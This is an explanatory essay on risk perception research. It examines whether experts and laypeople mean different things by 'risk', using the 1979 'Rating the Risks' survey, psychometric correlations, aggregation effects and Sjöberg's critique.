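# Do experts and laypeople mean different things by "risk" in surveys?

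## What a risk rating can and cannot tell us

Research on risk perception studies how people judge the dangers of activities and technologies such as driving, vaccination or nuclear power. It relies on risk ratings, which are the numbers or scale positions that survey respondents give for how risky something is. Comparative surveys put the same risk questions to experts and laypeople, and the answers often differ. In a US example from *Risk Perceptions* (Bostrom, 1997), experts in a 1987 Environmental Protection Agency study ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. Opinion polls from about the same time placed indoor air pollution much lower, and chemical waste and water pollution highest. The agency's scientific advisers later urged it to work where it could reduce risk most, which on the experts' ranking could mean spending at least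 as much on radon as on cleaning up toxic waste sites.

Experts' and laypeople's risk rankings don't show why each group chose its order. The best-known explanation, from 1979, is that experts rate hazards by the deaths they cause, while laypeople also weigh other qualities of the hazards. The rankings could also differ if both groups meant the same thing by "risk" but believed different facts or used the rating scale differently.

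### Three sources of a gap

Two people can agree on the facts about a hazard but define risk differently. Fischhoff (1989), in *Risk*, gives an example from coal mining. Over 30 years, accidental deaths per ton of coal had fallen a great deal, while accidental deaths per employee had risen slightly, because each miner produced more. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal can call the mines safer and a union leader can call them more dangerous, even though they agree on the facts. Both count only deaths, so saying that "experts count deaths" does not specify a single definition of risk.

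Definitions of risk can also differ over whose risk counts. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996) deliberately left this open in their survey of residents of Norwich, England, reported in *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks*. Respondents seemed to rate mugging by the danger to themselves and those close to them, and ozone depletion by the danger to the whole world. Some thought of AIDS as a matter of personal behaviour, others as an epidemic in Africa.

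People have a difference of belief when they count the same things as risk but disagree about how likely or how large the harm is. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1986) uses pesticides as an example. Someone who thinks pesticides could never cause a catastrophe gives them a low rating, and someone who thinks they could gives them a high one. Both count the possibility of catastrophe as part of risk, so evidence about pesticides could in principle lead them to agree.

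The remaining source is the response scale. Slovic and colleagues describe one respondent who feels strongly about some hazards but avoids extreme numbers, and another who has milder views but uses the whole scale. The milder person can end up giving the higher rating. Open-ended scales can also make ratings hard to compare. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), by the same three psychologists, respondents gave 10 to the least risky of 30 items and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant 20 times as risky. Two people who start from different "least risky" items are therefore measuring in different units. People also tend to bunch their numerical estimates together, which Bostrom calls compression, so they overestimate small frequencies and underestimate large ones.

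Researchers can remove some of this by converting each person's ratings to ranks. But ranks discard the overall level of the ratings, which is what is in question when one group seems to rate a hazard too low.

### Two hazards with the same expected deaths

The National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks* (1989) uses "hazard" to mean something with the potential to do harm, and "risk" to include the probability of that harm. A district hit by a severe hurricane once every 200 years faces the same hazard as a district hit once every 20 years, but a tenth of the risk. One common way to combine harm and probability in a single figure is to calculate expected annual fatalities, by multiplying the number of deaths each possible event would cause by its yearly probability and adding up the results.

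Suppose that hazard A kills 100 people a year in separate accidents, one victim at a time. Hazard B is a dam above a city. In any year it has a probability of 1 in 1,000 of bursting and killing 100,000 people at once, and otherwise it kills nobody. The expected annual fatalities are:

- Hazard A: 100
- Hazard B: 100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100

A and B would be very different to live with. Over a century, A kills about 10,000 people. B has roughly a 10 percent chance of causing at least one disaster that kills 100,000 people in that time, and otherwise kills no one. Fischhoff points out that an average of this kind ignores how deaths are spread over time, so a steady yearly toll and a rare catastrophe can have the same average.

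Several qualities could lead someone to rate B higher. Catastrophic potential is the capacity of a hazard to kill many people in one event, and B has far more of it. Dread is a rating of how far people react to a hazard with gut-level fear rather than calm thought. Harm is irreversible if it does not heal by itself and nobody can undo it. Every death is irreversible, but a disaster can destroy more than the lives it takes. If the 100,000 victims were the only speakers of a language, the language would die out with them, but it would survive 100 scattered deaths a year. A person may also simply prefer preventing many deaths in one event to preventing the same expected number spread over separate events. This preference is called catastrophe aversion.

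Someone who accepts the figures and still rates B above A is counting something besides expected deaths. A person who counts only expected deaths and rates B higher must either disbelieve the figures or have combined them wrongly. For example, a respondent who thinks the dam has a 1 in 100 chance of bursting each year should calculate 1,000 expected deaths a year, ten times the toll of A. Because the same person rated both hazards on the same scale, differences in how people use the scale can't explain the result, as they could if we compared two people's ratings of one hazard.

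The distinction matters most for practitioners, people who work in the field a survey asks about rather than in risk assessment. Imagine an engineer at the dam who accepts the 1 in 1,000 figure, counts expected deaths, and gives the dam the same modest rating as hazard A. A resident downstream accepts the same figure but counts catastrophic potential, and gives a much higher rating. The engineer's rating is lower, but the engineer hasn't underestimated anything. Now imagine a colleague who counts catastrophic potential as the resident does, but believes the dam would burst only once in a million years. This colleague may give the same survey answer as the engineer while being badly wrong about the danger. Better data on dam failures could correct the colleague but wouldn't change the engineer's rating, because the engineer and the resident disagree about what ought to count. Fischhoff treats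 that as a question of values that affects how a society spends its safety money.

Real differences between groups of scientists pose the same problem. Bostrom cites a survey in which life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists saw more risk than those working as business consultants. Scientists' jobs might affect what they believe about a hazard or what they count as risk, or scientists with different views might choose different jobs.

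### The psychometric method

Most of the evidence on what people count as risk comes from the psychometric method. Researchers ask people to rate a list of hazards for risk and for qualities such as how voluntary exposure is, how well science understands the hazard, and how much dread it evokes. They usually average the answers across respondents, so each hazard has one score per scale, and then analyze how the scales are statistically related.

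The main tool is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation near 1 between risk and dread means that the hazards with the highest dread scores also have the highest risk ratings, while a correlation near 0 means that the two have almost no linear relationship. In Slovic and colleagues' data on 95 laypeople and 30 hazards, average risk ratings correlated 0.68 with dread, 0.71 with severity (the likelihood that a mishap would prove fatal), 0.30 with catastrophic potential, and about zero with voluntariness.

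These numbers don't establish which qualities make up a lay definition of risk. Dread might raise a hazard's risk rating, or people might dread a hazard because they believe it kills. Dread and severity correlated at 0.90 among the Norwich averages, so the two are very hard to separate. Correlations also don't reflect differences in overall level. If one group rated every hazard exactly half as high as another group did, the two sets of ratings would still correlate perfectly. And respondents can only rate the qualities researchers ask about. Slovic and colleagues mention an open-ended survey in which nobody raised harm to future generations, although people readily rate hazards on it when asked.

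A more direct test is to ask the same people about both risk and deaths. Marris and colleagues had 131 Norwich residents score 13 issues from 1 to 5, once for how much risk each carried and once for how many people die from it each year. The average scores correlated at only 0.33. Nuclear power, ozone depletion and genetic engineering averaged 3.7 or more for risk but 2.7 or less for deaths. Because the same people answered both questions, the mismatch cannot be due to two groups holding different beliefs. The researchers concluded that their respondents took "riskiness" to mean more than the number of casualties.

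That is probably right, but the test does not rule out that respondents judge risk by expected deaths alone. People asked how many die every year may answer for a normal year, when hazard B kills no one. A respondent who thought a disastrous accident likely enough could therefore give nuclear power a low score for yearly deaths and a high one for risk while counting only expected deaths. Thirteen issues is also a small sample for a correlation.

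### Group averages and individuals

Averages can hide disagreement altogether. When the Norwich respondents rated how far people choose their exposure to accidents in the home, 41 placed it towards the voluntary end of the scale and 38 towards the involuntary end. The mean rating was 3.0, the exact midpoint, which matches neither group's view.

Averages can also make a relationship look far stronger than it is among individuals. In the averaged ratings of the 95 laypeople studied by Slovic and colleagues, the correlation between dread and risk was 0.68. When the researchers tested each hazard separately to see whether people who dreaded it more also rated it riskier, the correlation averaged 0.19.

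A small invented example shows how this can happen. Let each person's risk rating of a hazard be the sum of a part that everyone shares and a personal part. The shared part varies from hazard to hazard with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and the personal part with a variance of 3. Dread ratings contain the same shared part, plus a personal part of their own that is unrelated to the one in the risk ratings and also has a variance of 3. For a single person, the correlation between risk and dread across hazards is then

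1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25.

Averaging over 95 people makes the personal parts mostly cancel. Their variance shrinks to 3/95, and the correlation becomes

1 / (1 + 3/95) ≈ 0.97.

When we compare the 95 people's ratings of a single hazard, the correlation is 0, because the shared part is the same for everyone and the personal parts are unrelated. The same set of ratings therefore gives a correlation of 0.25, 0.97 or 0, depending on how the researcher analyzes it.

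The fall from 0.68 to 0.19 therefore mixes two changes, because the researchers both stopped averaging and switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005) warned about this in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*. To separate the two changes, they had 30 people in Pennsylvania rate 34 environmental hazards and analysed the answers in all four ways. The table gives the share of the variation in overall risk ratings that could be accounted for by three groups of qualities: ecological impacts, aesthetic impacts and scientific understanding.

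| | Comparing hazards | Comparing people |
|---|---|---|
| With averaging | 81% | 66% |
| Without averaging (mean of separate analyses) | 62% | 48% |

The two changes lower the figure by about the same amount. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, a follow-up with more familiar hazards in Santiago, Chile, reports similar results. A weak correlation across people also doesn't prove that a quality is unimportant to them. If everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread cannot explain why some people rate its risk higher than others do, even if it drives every rating.

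The 62 percent is still a generous figure, because the analysis fitted a separate pattern to each person. Willis and colleagues also tried to predict individuals' ratings of ecological risk from the pattern in the group averages. That pattern accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the average ratings, but only 46 percent, on average, of the variation in one person's ratings. All three groups of qualities mattered in the averages. Yet while 22 of the 30 people clearly gave higher ratings to hazards with larger ecological impacts, only nine clearly responded to the aesthetic damage and six to how well scientists understood the hazard. A "lay definition of risk" drawn from averages can therefore include qualities that most of the laypeople in the sample showed little sign of using.

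## The view that experts count deaths and laypeople count more

The best-known explanation of the gap rests on averages too, but Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein used more than correlations between risk and dread. They also asked laypeople to estimate how many people each hazard kills in an average year and in a disastrous one, which let them check whether lay risk ratings followed lay beliefs about deaths.

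The work began as a reply to the engineer Chauncey Starr, whose 1969 argument Slovic and colleagues summarise in their 1986 chapter. Starr assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities, so past statistics would show which risks people accept. He calculated that, for the same benefit, the public tolerates about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities such as skiing as from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. The psychologists preferred to ask people. In 1978, for *How safe is safe enough?*, they and two colleagues had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, rate 30 activities and technologies for risk, acceptable risk and benefit. The members thought most current risks were too high, and their risk ratings bore little relation to their benefit ratings.

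### The question in the 1979 survey

*Rating the Risks* compared how three lay groups and 15 experts rated 30 hazards, from smoking and handguns to vaccinations and nuclear power. The lay groups were 40 League members, 30 college students and 25 business and professional people from a club called the Active Club. The experts came from around the United States and assessed risk professionally. They included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer, a biochemist and a government regulator of hazardous materials. Critics have objected that the expert group was too small and mixed. Few of the 15 can have worked with more than one or two of the hazards. Fischhoff remarks that even the most accomplished scientists are laypeople outside their training. A biochemist rating mountain climbing is one example. The experts shared a way of thinking about risk more than knowledge of the 30 hazards.

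Respondents were asked to consider all the ways someone might die from each item, including the deaths of coal miners for electric power and of cyclists and pedestrians for motor vehicles. They then ordered the items by risk and scored each in proportion to the least risky. They were encouraged to cross-check their numbers until they believed them.

The survey asked about the risk of death, which affects what the answers can show about each group. Experts whose ratings followed death rates were following the instructions, and might have counted many other things if asked simply how risky nuclear power was. Laypeople whose ratings departed from death rates did so despite the instructions. This makes the lay result more informative if the extra considerations were part of what they meant by risk. But strong feelings about a hazard could equally have influenced answers that should have been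 about deaths.

The instructions also left some room for different ways of counting deaths. Mountain climbing kills few people in total but a large share of those who do it, so a respondent would rank it high by the danger to a climber and near the bottom by total deaths. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a school lesson built on the same 30 hazards, mixes up the two measures. It has pupils rank the activities by an individual's risk of dying in a given year, then compare their ranking with one based on total deaths.

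### How closely the ratings followed deaths

All three lay groups saw motorcycles, other motor vehicles and handguns as very risky, and vaccinations, home appliances and power mowers as fairly safe. They differed on nuclear power. The League members and the students ranked it the riskiest of the 30, while the Active Club members ranked it eighth. The experts rated nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing much lower than the lay groups did, and electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays higher.

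The researchers found technical estimates of annual US deaths for 25 of the hazards. Some were counts of known victims, while others were inferences about poorly understood processes. For nuclear power, the published estimates ranged from 16 to 600 deaths a year. The experts' average ratings correlated 0.92 with these figures. Among the lay groups, the correlation was 0.62 for the League, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common, so annual deaths could account for about 85 percent of the variation in the experts' ratings and between 25 and 38 percent in the lay groups' ratings. *Rating the Risks* calls risk and annual fatalities "synonymous" for the experts.

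Random noise probably doesn't explain the difference, because averaging removes more noise from a large group than from a small one, and the experts were the smallest of the four groups. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation, since laypeople might count only deaths but not know how many there are.

The researchers tested this by asking League members and students to estimate annual deaths. The table, drawn from the results reprinted in the *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, shows the seven hazards on which experts and laypeople disagreed most noticeably. The ranks run from 1 (most deaths) to 25.

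| Hazard | Technical estimate of annual deaths (rank) | League members' estimate (rank) | Higher risk rating from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 14,000 (5) | 660 (9) | Experts |
| Swimming | 3,000 (joint 6) | 930 (7) | Experts |
| Surgery | 2,800 (8) | 2,500 (5) | Experts |
| X-rays | 2,300 (9) | 90 (19) | Experts |
| Police work | 160 (17) | 460 (11) | Laypeople |
| Nuclear power | 100 (20) | 20 (25) | Laypeople |
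| Mountain climbing | 30 (21) | 50 (22) | Laypeople |

Beliefs about deaths can explain part of this list. League members thought X-rays killed 90 people a year, while the technical estimate was 2,300, so a member who judged risk only by deaths would still have rated X-rays lower than the experts did. Electric power and police work fit the same pattern. Surgery doesn't fit, because it ranked higher in League members' estimates of deaths than in the technical estimates, yet they gave it a lower risk rating than the experts did. Mountain climbing and swimming hardly change rank between the two sets of death estimates.

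The most striking case is nuclear power, which both the League members and the students rated as the greatest risk of all 30 hazards. Both groups also gave it the lowest annual death toll, lower than food colouring or spray cans. Their estimates of 20 and 27 deaths were below the technical figure of 100, so they didn't rate it highest because they thought it killed many people in an ordinary year.

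Across all 25 hazards, the lay death estimates separated the large killers from the small ones quite well, despite the compression usual in such estimates. On a logarithmic scale, where going from 10 deaths to 100 counts as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000, the League's estimates correlate 0.88 with the technical figures and the students' 0.81. These correlations look far better than the 0.50 to 0.62 for lay risk ratings, but the comparison is fair only if those also used logarithms. In raw numbers, where smoking, alcohol and cars dominate, the League's 0.88 falls to about 0.56. The argument doesn't depend on this comparison, though, because no choice of scale can explain why a hazard ranked last for deaths is ranked first for risk. Slovic and colleagues wrote in 1986 that laypeople's risk ratings tend to differ from their own estimates of annual deaths as well as from the experts'.

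### The disaster multiplier

An estimate of deaths in an average year doesn't count a reactor accident that hasn't happened yet. The researchers therefore also asked respondents how many times more deaths there would be if the coming year were particularly disastrous. Multiplying this number, the disaster multiplier, by a respondent's estimate for an average year gives the deaths they would expect in a disastrous year. For example, someone who thinks nuclear power kills 20 people in an average year and gives a multiplier of 5,000 expects 100,000 deaths in a disastrous one.

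Many respondents did imagine something on that scale. Almost 40 percent expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and over 25 percent expected 100,000 or more. The official Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated that the worst credible accident, in the worst weather and near the densest population, would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. A quarter of the respondents were therefore at or above

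100,000 / 3,300 ≈ 30

times the official figure. For most of the other hazards disaster played only a small role, but *Rating the Risks* attributes much or all of the mismatch between risk ratings and annual deaths for nuclear power to its potential for disaster.

The respondents and the official analysts were both estimating deaths in a very bad year, so the factor of 30 between their totals reflects different beliefs about how many people would die.

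The factor matters less than it seems, however, unless beliefs about probability differ as well. The official study put the odds against its worst accident at about 2,000,000 to 1 for the next year, with 100 reactors running. At those odds, even an accident that killed 100,000 people would add only

100,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.05

expected deaths a year, far too few to move nuclear power up anyone's list. By the League's own estimate, motor vehicles killed 28,000 people a year. For a League member who counted only expected deaths to rate nuclear power above cars, a disaster killing 100,000 would need a probability of about 28 percent every year.

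The disaster multiplier gives a size and no probability, so it can't show whether respondents believed anything like that. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) provides some evidence. Opponents of nuclear power, when they described their mental picture of an accident, expected a serious one within their lifetime, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths. If "likely within my lifetime" means a 50 percent chance over 50 years, or about 1.4 percent a year, a toll of 100,000 comes to roughly 1,400 expected deaths a year, and a toll of a million to 14,000. Among the League's estimates for the other hazards, 1,400 would place nuclear power seventh, just behind motorcycles, and 14,000 would place it second, behind only motor vehicles. Someone who anticipated a million deaths could therefore rank nuclear power very near the top by counting only expected deaths.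 For someone who anticipated 100,000, another consideration would have to explain a good part of such a high ranking.

None of this shows that the laypeople had the facts wrong and the official study had them right. Official reviewers in 1978, quoted by Slovic and colleagues, were "certain" that the Reactor Safety Study had understated its margins of error but could not say by how much. The physicist John Holdren argued that reactors are so complicated that an analysis of them may well contain serious mistakes, and that this possibility makes a tiny calculated probability meaningless. Simple arithmetic supports his argument. If there is a 1 percent chance that the analysts missed something and the true yearly probability is 1 in 1,000, that possibility alone contributes 1 in 100,000, which is 20 times the official figure. The figure of 3,300 also covers only prompt deaths. If some respondents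 included later deaths from cancer, part of the factor of 30 reflects a difference in definition.

The lay figures are no more reliable. In an experiment that *Facts vs. Fears* describes, people who estimated the lethality of influenza directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others were told that 80 million people catch it in a normal year and estimated how many die, which worked out at 6 per 100,000. Rewording the question changed the answer by a factor of more than 60, so a factor of 30 between laypeople and officials is only a rough indication of what people imagine.

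### Dread and the other qualities

All four groups also rated the 30 hazards on nine qualities that earlier writers had thought important. The scales covered whether exposure is voluntary, whether the harm is immediate, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how far those exposed can control it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale, unlike ordinary electric power and X-rays, the hazards on the list most similar to it.

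For the League members and students, four measures together predicted average risk ratings with a multiple correlation of 0.95, accounting for about 90 percent of the variation. The measures were their death estimates, their disaster multipliers, and their ratings of dread and lethality. With random data, four measures would account for only about 14 percent of the variation in 30 numbers, so chance doesn't explain the result. The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

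This is the best evidence for a difference of definition because *Rating the Risks* also found that the four groups gave very similar average ratings on the nine scales. The experts agreed with the laypeople that nuclear power was involuntary, poorly understood, potentially catastrophic and dreaded, but they didn't let any of that affect how risky they said it was. One would expect two groups to describe a hazard alike and still rate its risk differently if they disagreed about what "risk" includes.

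The design of the scales weakens this argument but doesn't overturn it. Respondents used the dread scale to rate how people in general react to a hazard, so an expert could report that the public dreads nuclear power without personally dreading it. Respondents can also agree on the kind of harm but not the amount. An expert and a student can both place nuclear power at the catastrophic end of a seven-point scale while one has 3,300 deaths in mind and the other 100,000. None of the nine scales covers probability, so the groups may have differed sharply over how likely a disaster was and still have given the same ratings.

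Irreversibility was not among the nine qualities. Delayed, fatal and catastrophic harms are often irreversible, but the researchers didn't ask people to rate whether the damage could be undone. In later work they added the threat to future generations and how easily people can reduce a risk. These are closer to irreversibility, but a toxic waste dump can threaten people for a century even if a later government could clean it up. People did mention irreversibility when they spoke freely. In *Facts vs. Fears*, opponents of nuclear power expected an accident to do irreparable damage to the environment over a vast area. Some commentators thought that fear of irreversible contamination explained the dread of nuclear power. Slovic and colleagues doubted this, because people don't dread medical X-rays, which carry similar risks of cancer and genetic damage. They suspected that the association with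 nuclear weapons made the difference. Without a scale for irreversibility, they couldn't use the data to test which explanation was right.

### Extensions in the 1980s

Hazards that score high on one scale often score high on several others, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical technique that replaces overlapping scales with a few underlying ones. Two factors appeared repeatedly, in lay and expert groups and with different lists of hazards. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of methods for analysing decisions, describes them as dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk combines dread with lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of the risks. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, unobservable, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. The higher a hazard scored on the dread factor, the riskier laypeople thought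 it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings were much less closely related to the factors.

Factor analysis merges the scales, which gives a tidy description of lay opinion but makes it harder to tell how laypeople define risk. A person could sensibly include catastrophic potential in a measure of risk, whereas dread may only be a result of judging a hazard risky. Once both are part of a single score, a high correlation between that score and risk ratings can't show which of them laypeople were using.

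The researchers also asked how much more a society should mind many deaths at once. One common proposal treats the social cost of an accident that kills N people as N raised to a power α, with α greater than 1 if large accidents count for more than their share. Applied to the two hazards in the previous section with α = 1.2, hazard A still has a cost of 100 a year, because its victims die one at a time. The dam has a yearly cost of

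100,000^1.2 × 1/1,000 = 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000.

A person who measured risk this way would rate the dam ten times as risky as A while agreeing about every fact.

Slovic and colleagues didn't think any formula of this kind could describe how people respond to accidents. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, and scientists expected few if any cancer deaths from it. Yet it transformed the American nuclear industry. Zero raised to any power is still zero, so the formula gives the accident no impact. Slovic and colleagues argued that accidents also carry information about future trouble. People who had thought reactors safe took Three Mile Island as a warning that worse could follow.

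That is a plausible account of the public reaction, but it doesn't clearly support the view that laypeople count more than deaths. Someone who decides after a near miss that a meltdown is more likely has changed a belief, but could be measuring risk by expected deaths both before and after. The reaction to Three Mile Island shows that the number of people killed in an accident is a poor guide to its consequences for society. It doesn't show how many of those consequences came from a different idea of risk and how many from new fears about the facts.

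The researchers' claims became more cautious. In 1979 they inferred that risk and annual deaths were the same thing to experts. In 1986 they wrote that experts "appear to focus on expected annual mortality", that lay ratings are also sensitive to other factors, and that some conflicts over risk may result from differing definitions. This weaker claim fits the evidence better because it allows for conflicts with other causes, such as the one over X-rays, where experts and laypeople held very different beliefs about the number of deaths.

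### Whether the broader concept is a better one

Even if laypeople count more than experts, these surveys can't show who counts the right things. Fischhoff argues in his 1989 guide that terms such as "risk" and "benefit" look technical but have ethical values built into their definitions. His example is cost-benefit analysts, who seldom remind readers that their calculations add up costs and benefits but ignore who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. An analyst who adopts that method has already decided that fairness is a separate matter. Fischhoff suggests that members of the public who notice this can ask whose interests an analysis serves.

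On this view, the distinction between the "actual" risk that experts measure and the "perceived" risk in the public mind is, as Fischhoff puts it, misconceived. Statistics can establish how many people a technology kills, but not whether its risk consists only of those deaths, so experts have no more authority on that point than anyone else. Fischhoff also lists separate sources of conflict between experts and laypeople, including disagreement about the facts, about which problem they are solving, and about what is feasible.

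Slovic went further and praised the lay concept of risk. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) wrote that laypeople's views about risk are strong, consistent and reasonable, and that their model of risk appears "much richer" than that of most technical experts. Slovic repeated the claim in a sole-authored 1987 article in *Science*, and it has become the most familiar version of the argument. It suggested a different response to gaps between experts and the public. Better information would be enough if laypeople were merely misinformed, but officials have a reason to listen to them if they care about things that experts leave out.

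But a concept of risk isn't automatically better because it includes more. Adding the colour of a power station, for example, wouldn't improve it. Each quality that laypeople include needs its own defence, and some are easier to defend than others. Few people would say that a threat to future generations is irrelevant to how a society should treat a hazard. It is less obvious that dread should count in addition to the harm people dread, particularly if the dread comes from vivid news coverage. Even when laypeople are right to care about fairness or consent, separate questions about them may serve laypeople better, because a single risk rating hides how much each one contributed.

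An earlier part of the 1985 paper casts doubt on the claim that lay views are consistent. In it, Slovic and colleagues argue that people often have no settled values about unfamiliar dangers, and that how a researcher poses a question can shape the answer. One of their examples is a person who is strongly averse to losing many lives at once, yet knows that a plane crash with 500 deaths moves them no more than one with 300. If values are that unsteady, respondents may put together part of the rich lay concept while filling in the questionnaire. Lay views are consistent on average, but averages were a poor guide to individuals in the Pennsylvania study of environmental hazards.

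The basic contrast has nevertheless survived in altered form. *Operational Research* still lists among the field's major lessons that experts often focus on the probability and severity of harm, while members of the public consider many other aspects. An expert described this way need not be counting annual deaths. Someone who considers severity as well as probability could rate a rare disaster far above a steady hazard with the same expected deaths. On the original account, the experts of 1979 would not have done so.

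## The view that experts and laypeople judge alike

Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, thinks the contrast between experts and laypeople is wrong about experts. In a 2002 article, he called the claim that expert risk judgments have a simple structure an "urban legend". In *Risk communication between experts and the public* (2007), he repeats the charge that researchers believed the claim without examining the data behind it.

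Critics of the 1979 survey have argued that experts' judgments resemble laypeople's in structure, level and accuracy, but the evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others. The structure of a group's judgments means which qualities of a hazard correlate with its risk rating. Two groups can have the same structure at different levels, for example if both give their highest ratings to the hazards they dread most, but one group's ratings are all half as high as the other's. They can also differ in accuracy, meaning how close their beliefs about deaths are to the true figures.

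### Sjöberg's objections to the 1979 sample

Sjöberg and other critics object that the 15 experts were too few and knew too little about most of the 30 hazards. He adds that in later surveys, specialists' ratings had much the same structure as the public's.

The small sample doesn't make the result a fluke. The experts' average ratings correlated 0.92 with annual deaths, and even critics of the survey accept that this is significantly higher than the correlation for any of the lay groups. But 0.92 describes the average of 15 people. Suppose each expert's rating is the sum of a part that follows annual deaths, with a variance of 1, and a personal part with a variance of 3 that has nothing to do with deaths or with the other experts' personal parts. One expert's ratings would then correlate with deaths at only

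1 / √(1 + 3) = 0.5,

while the average of 15 experts would correlate at

1 / √(1 + 3/15) ≈ 0.91.

The 1979 figure could therefore have come from experts whose individual ratings followed deaths quite loosely and who differed in what else they considered. The same assumptions would give the 40 members of the League of Women Voters a correlation of 0.96, but their actual correlation was 0.62. Averaging did not remove whatever pulled their ratings away from deaths, so they must largely have shared it, whether it was a mistaken belief about the death toll or a quality such as dread. The survey is good evidence that the experts shared no consideration besides deaths, but much weaker evidence that a typical expert considered only deaths.

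Sjöberg's own data come from specialists, above all Swedish experts on nuclear waste. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, concludes that experts' ratings have the same structure and level as the public's, except that experts rate the risks they are responsible for managing drastically lower than the public does. This pattern counts against the idea that a technical education gives people their own definition of risk, because they would presumably apply that definition to every hazard, not just the ones they manage.

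### How well qualities predict experts' ratings

If experts' ratings have the same structure as the public's, qualities of a risk such as controllability should predict both about equally well. For the public, these qualities explain only about 20 percent of the variation in individuals' ratings, according to Sjöberg (1996) in *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*.

*Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) provides comparable figures for experts. It compared 36 experienced Turkish helicopter pilots with 28 candidates in training. All were men who had attended the same military academy, but the pilots had flown for 2,412 hours on average and the candidates for 55. Both groups rated 13 kinds of incident, such as power loss and bird strikes, from 0 to 100 for riskiness. They then rated each incident on 15 qualities, including how far the pilot could stay in control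 and how likely an accident was to injure or kill someone.

For each incident, the researchers looked for qualities that predicted why some people rated it riskier than others did. They found at least one for ten of the 13 incidents in each group. Across those ten, the qualities accounted for an average of 23 percent of the variation among pilots and 26 percent among candidates. Chance probably contributed to both figures. With 15 unrelated qualities to try and the usual 5 percent threshold, a researcher would find at least one false predictor about half the time:

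1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54.

The similar percentages fit Sjöberg's view, but different qualities predicted each group's ratings. Pilots' ratings tended to correlate with features of the flight, such as altitude and darkness, and candidates' ratings with human factors, such as stress and crew coordination. Dread was not among the qualities listed. The two groups' ratings were about equally predictable, which is a weaker similarity than being predicted by the same qualities.

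Another result from the same study fits the 1979 account better than it fits Sjöberg's. The pilots' risk ratings correlated 0.29, on average, with how often each incident occurred, compared with −0.04 for the candidates. When Thomson and colleagues held frequency constant, the pilots' ratings still correlated 0.43 with their own judgment of how likely the incident was to cause injury or death. The researchers concluded that pilots treated risk as a combination of probability and consequences. Multiplying how often an incident happens by how likely it is to kill gives something close to expected deaths, so the pilots may have been making a rough estimate of what the 1979 experts supposedly meant by risk.

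However, the frequencies are an unreliable standard. The published percentages are consistent with a total of only 81 incidents, two of which would be main rotor blade failures. Bird strikes, lightning strikes and electrical failures had not occurred, but a pilot who rated them above zero was hardly making a mistake.

### The review of nine studies

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with laypeople. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately.

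One of the nine was the 1979 survey. In six of the other eight studies, the experts gave lower ratings than laypeople did. These experts were toxicologists (in two studies), nuclear scientists, aquatic scientists, computer scientists, and scientists in general. The exceptions were analysts of political risk in foreign countries, whose ratings closely matched those of undergraduates, and managers who prevent losses in oil and gas production.

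The studies did find differences, but Rowe and Wright argue that something other than expertise could have caused them. Age, sex, education and culture all affect risk ratings, and none of the researchers had matched their experts and laypeople on these. Several published few details about their respondents. Thomson and colleagues give the example of a later Dutch survey about the millennium bug, the fault that people feared would disable computers in 2000. Of the experts, 93 percent were men and 88 percent were highly educated, compared with 63 percent and 41 percent of the laypeople.

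How much could such an imbalance explain? Women tend to worry more than men about most risks. If women rated the millennium bug one point higher than men on average, the different share of men would produce a gap between experts and laypeople of

(0.93 − 0.63) × 1 = 0.3 points.

A one-point difference by education would add up to 0.47 points to the gap between experts and laypeople. Demographic differences can therefore create a modest gap even if expertise has no effect, but they can explain a very large one only if men and women, or people with more and less education, disagree a great deal. Matching the two groups also has a drawback, because computer experts tend to be young, educated men, and laypeople chosen to resemble them no longer represent the public.

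This objection also applies better to how high the ratings are than to their pattern across hazards. The students, League members and business people in the 1979 survey differed in age and occupation, yet all three groups' ratings followed annual deaths much less closely than the experts' did.

The review's other main objection is that researchers had hardly ever checked either group's judgements against the facts. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, write that the belief in experts' superior accuracy rested on the 1979 survey alone. They think even that comparison was unfair, because nobody had clearly told the laypeople that their answers would be compared with death rates. But the instructions asked everyone about the risk of dying, so any laypeople who rated other qualities were using a broader idea of risk than the experts.

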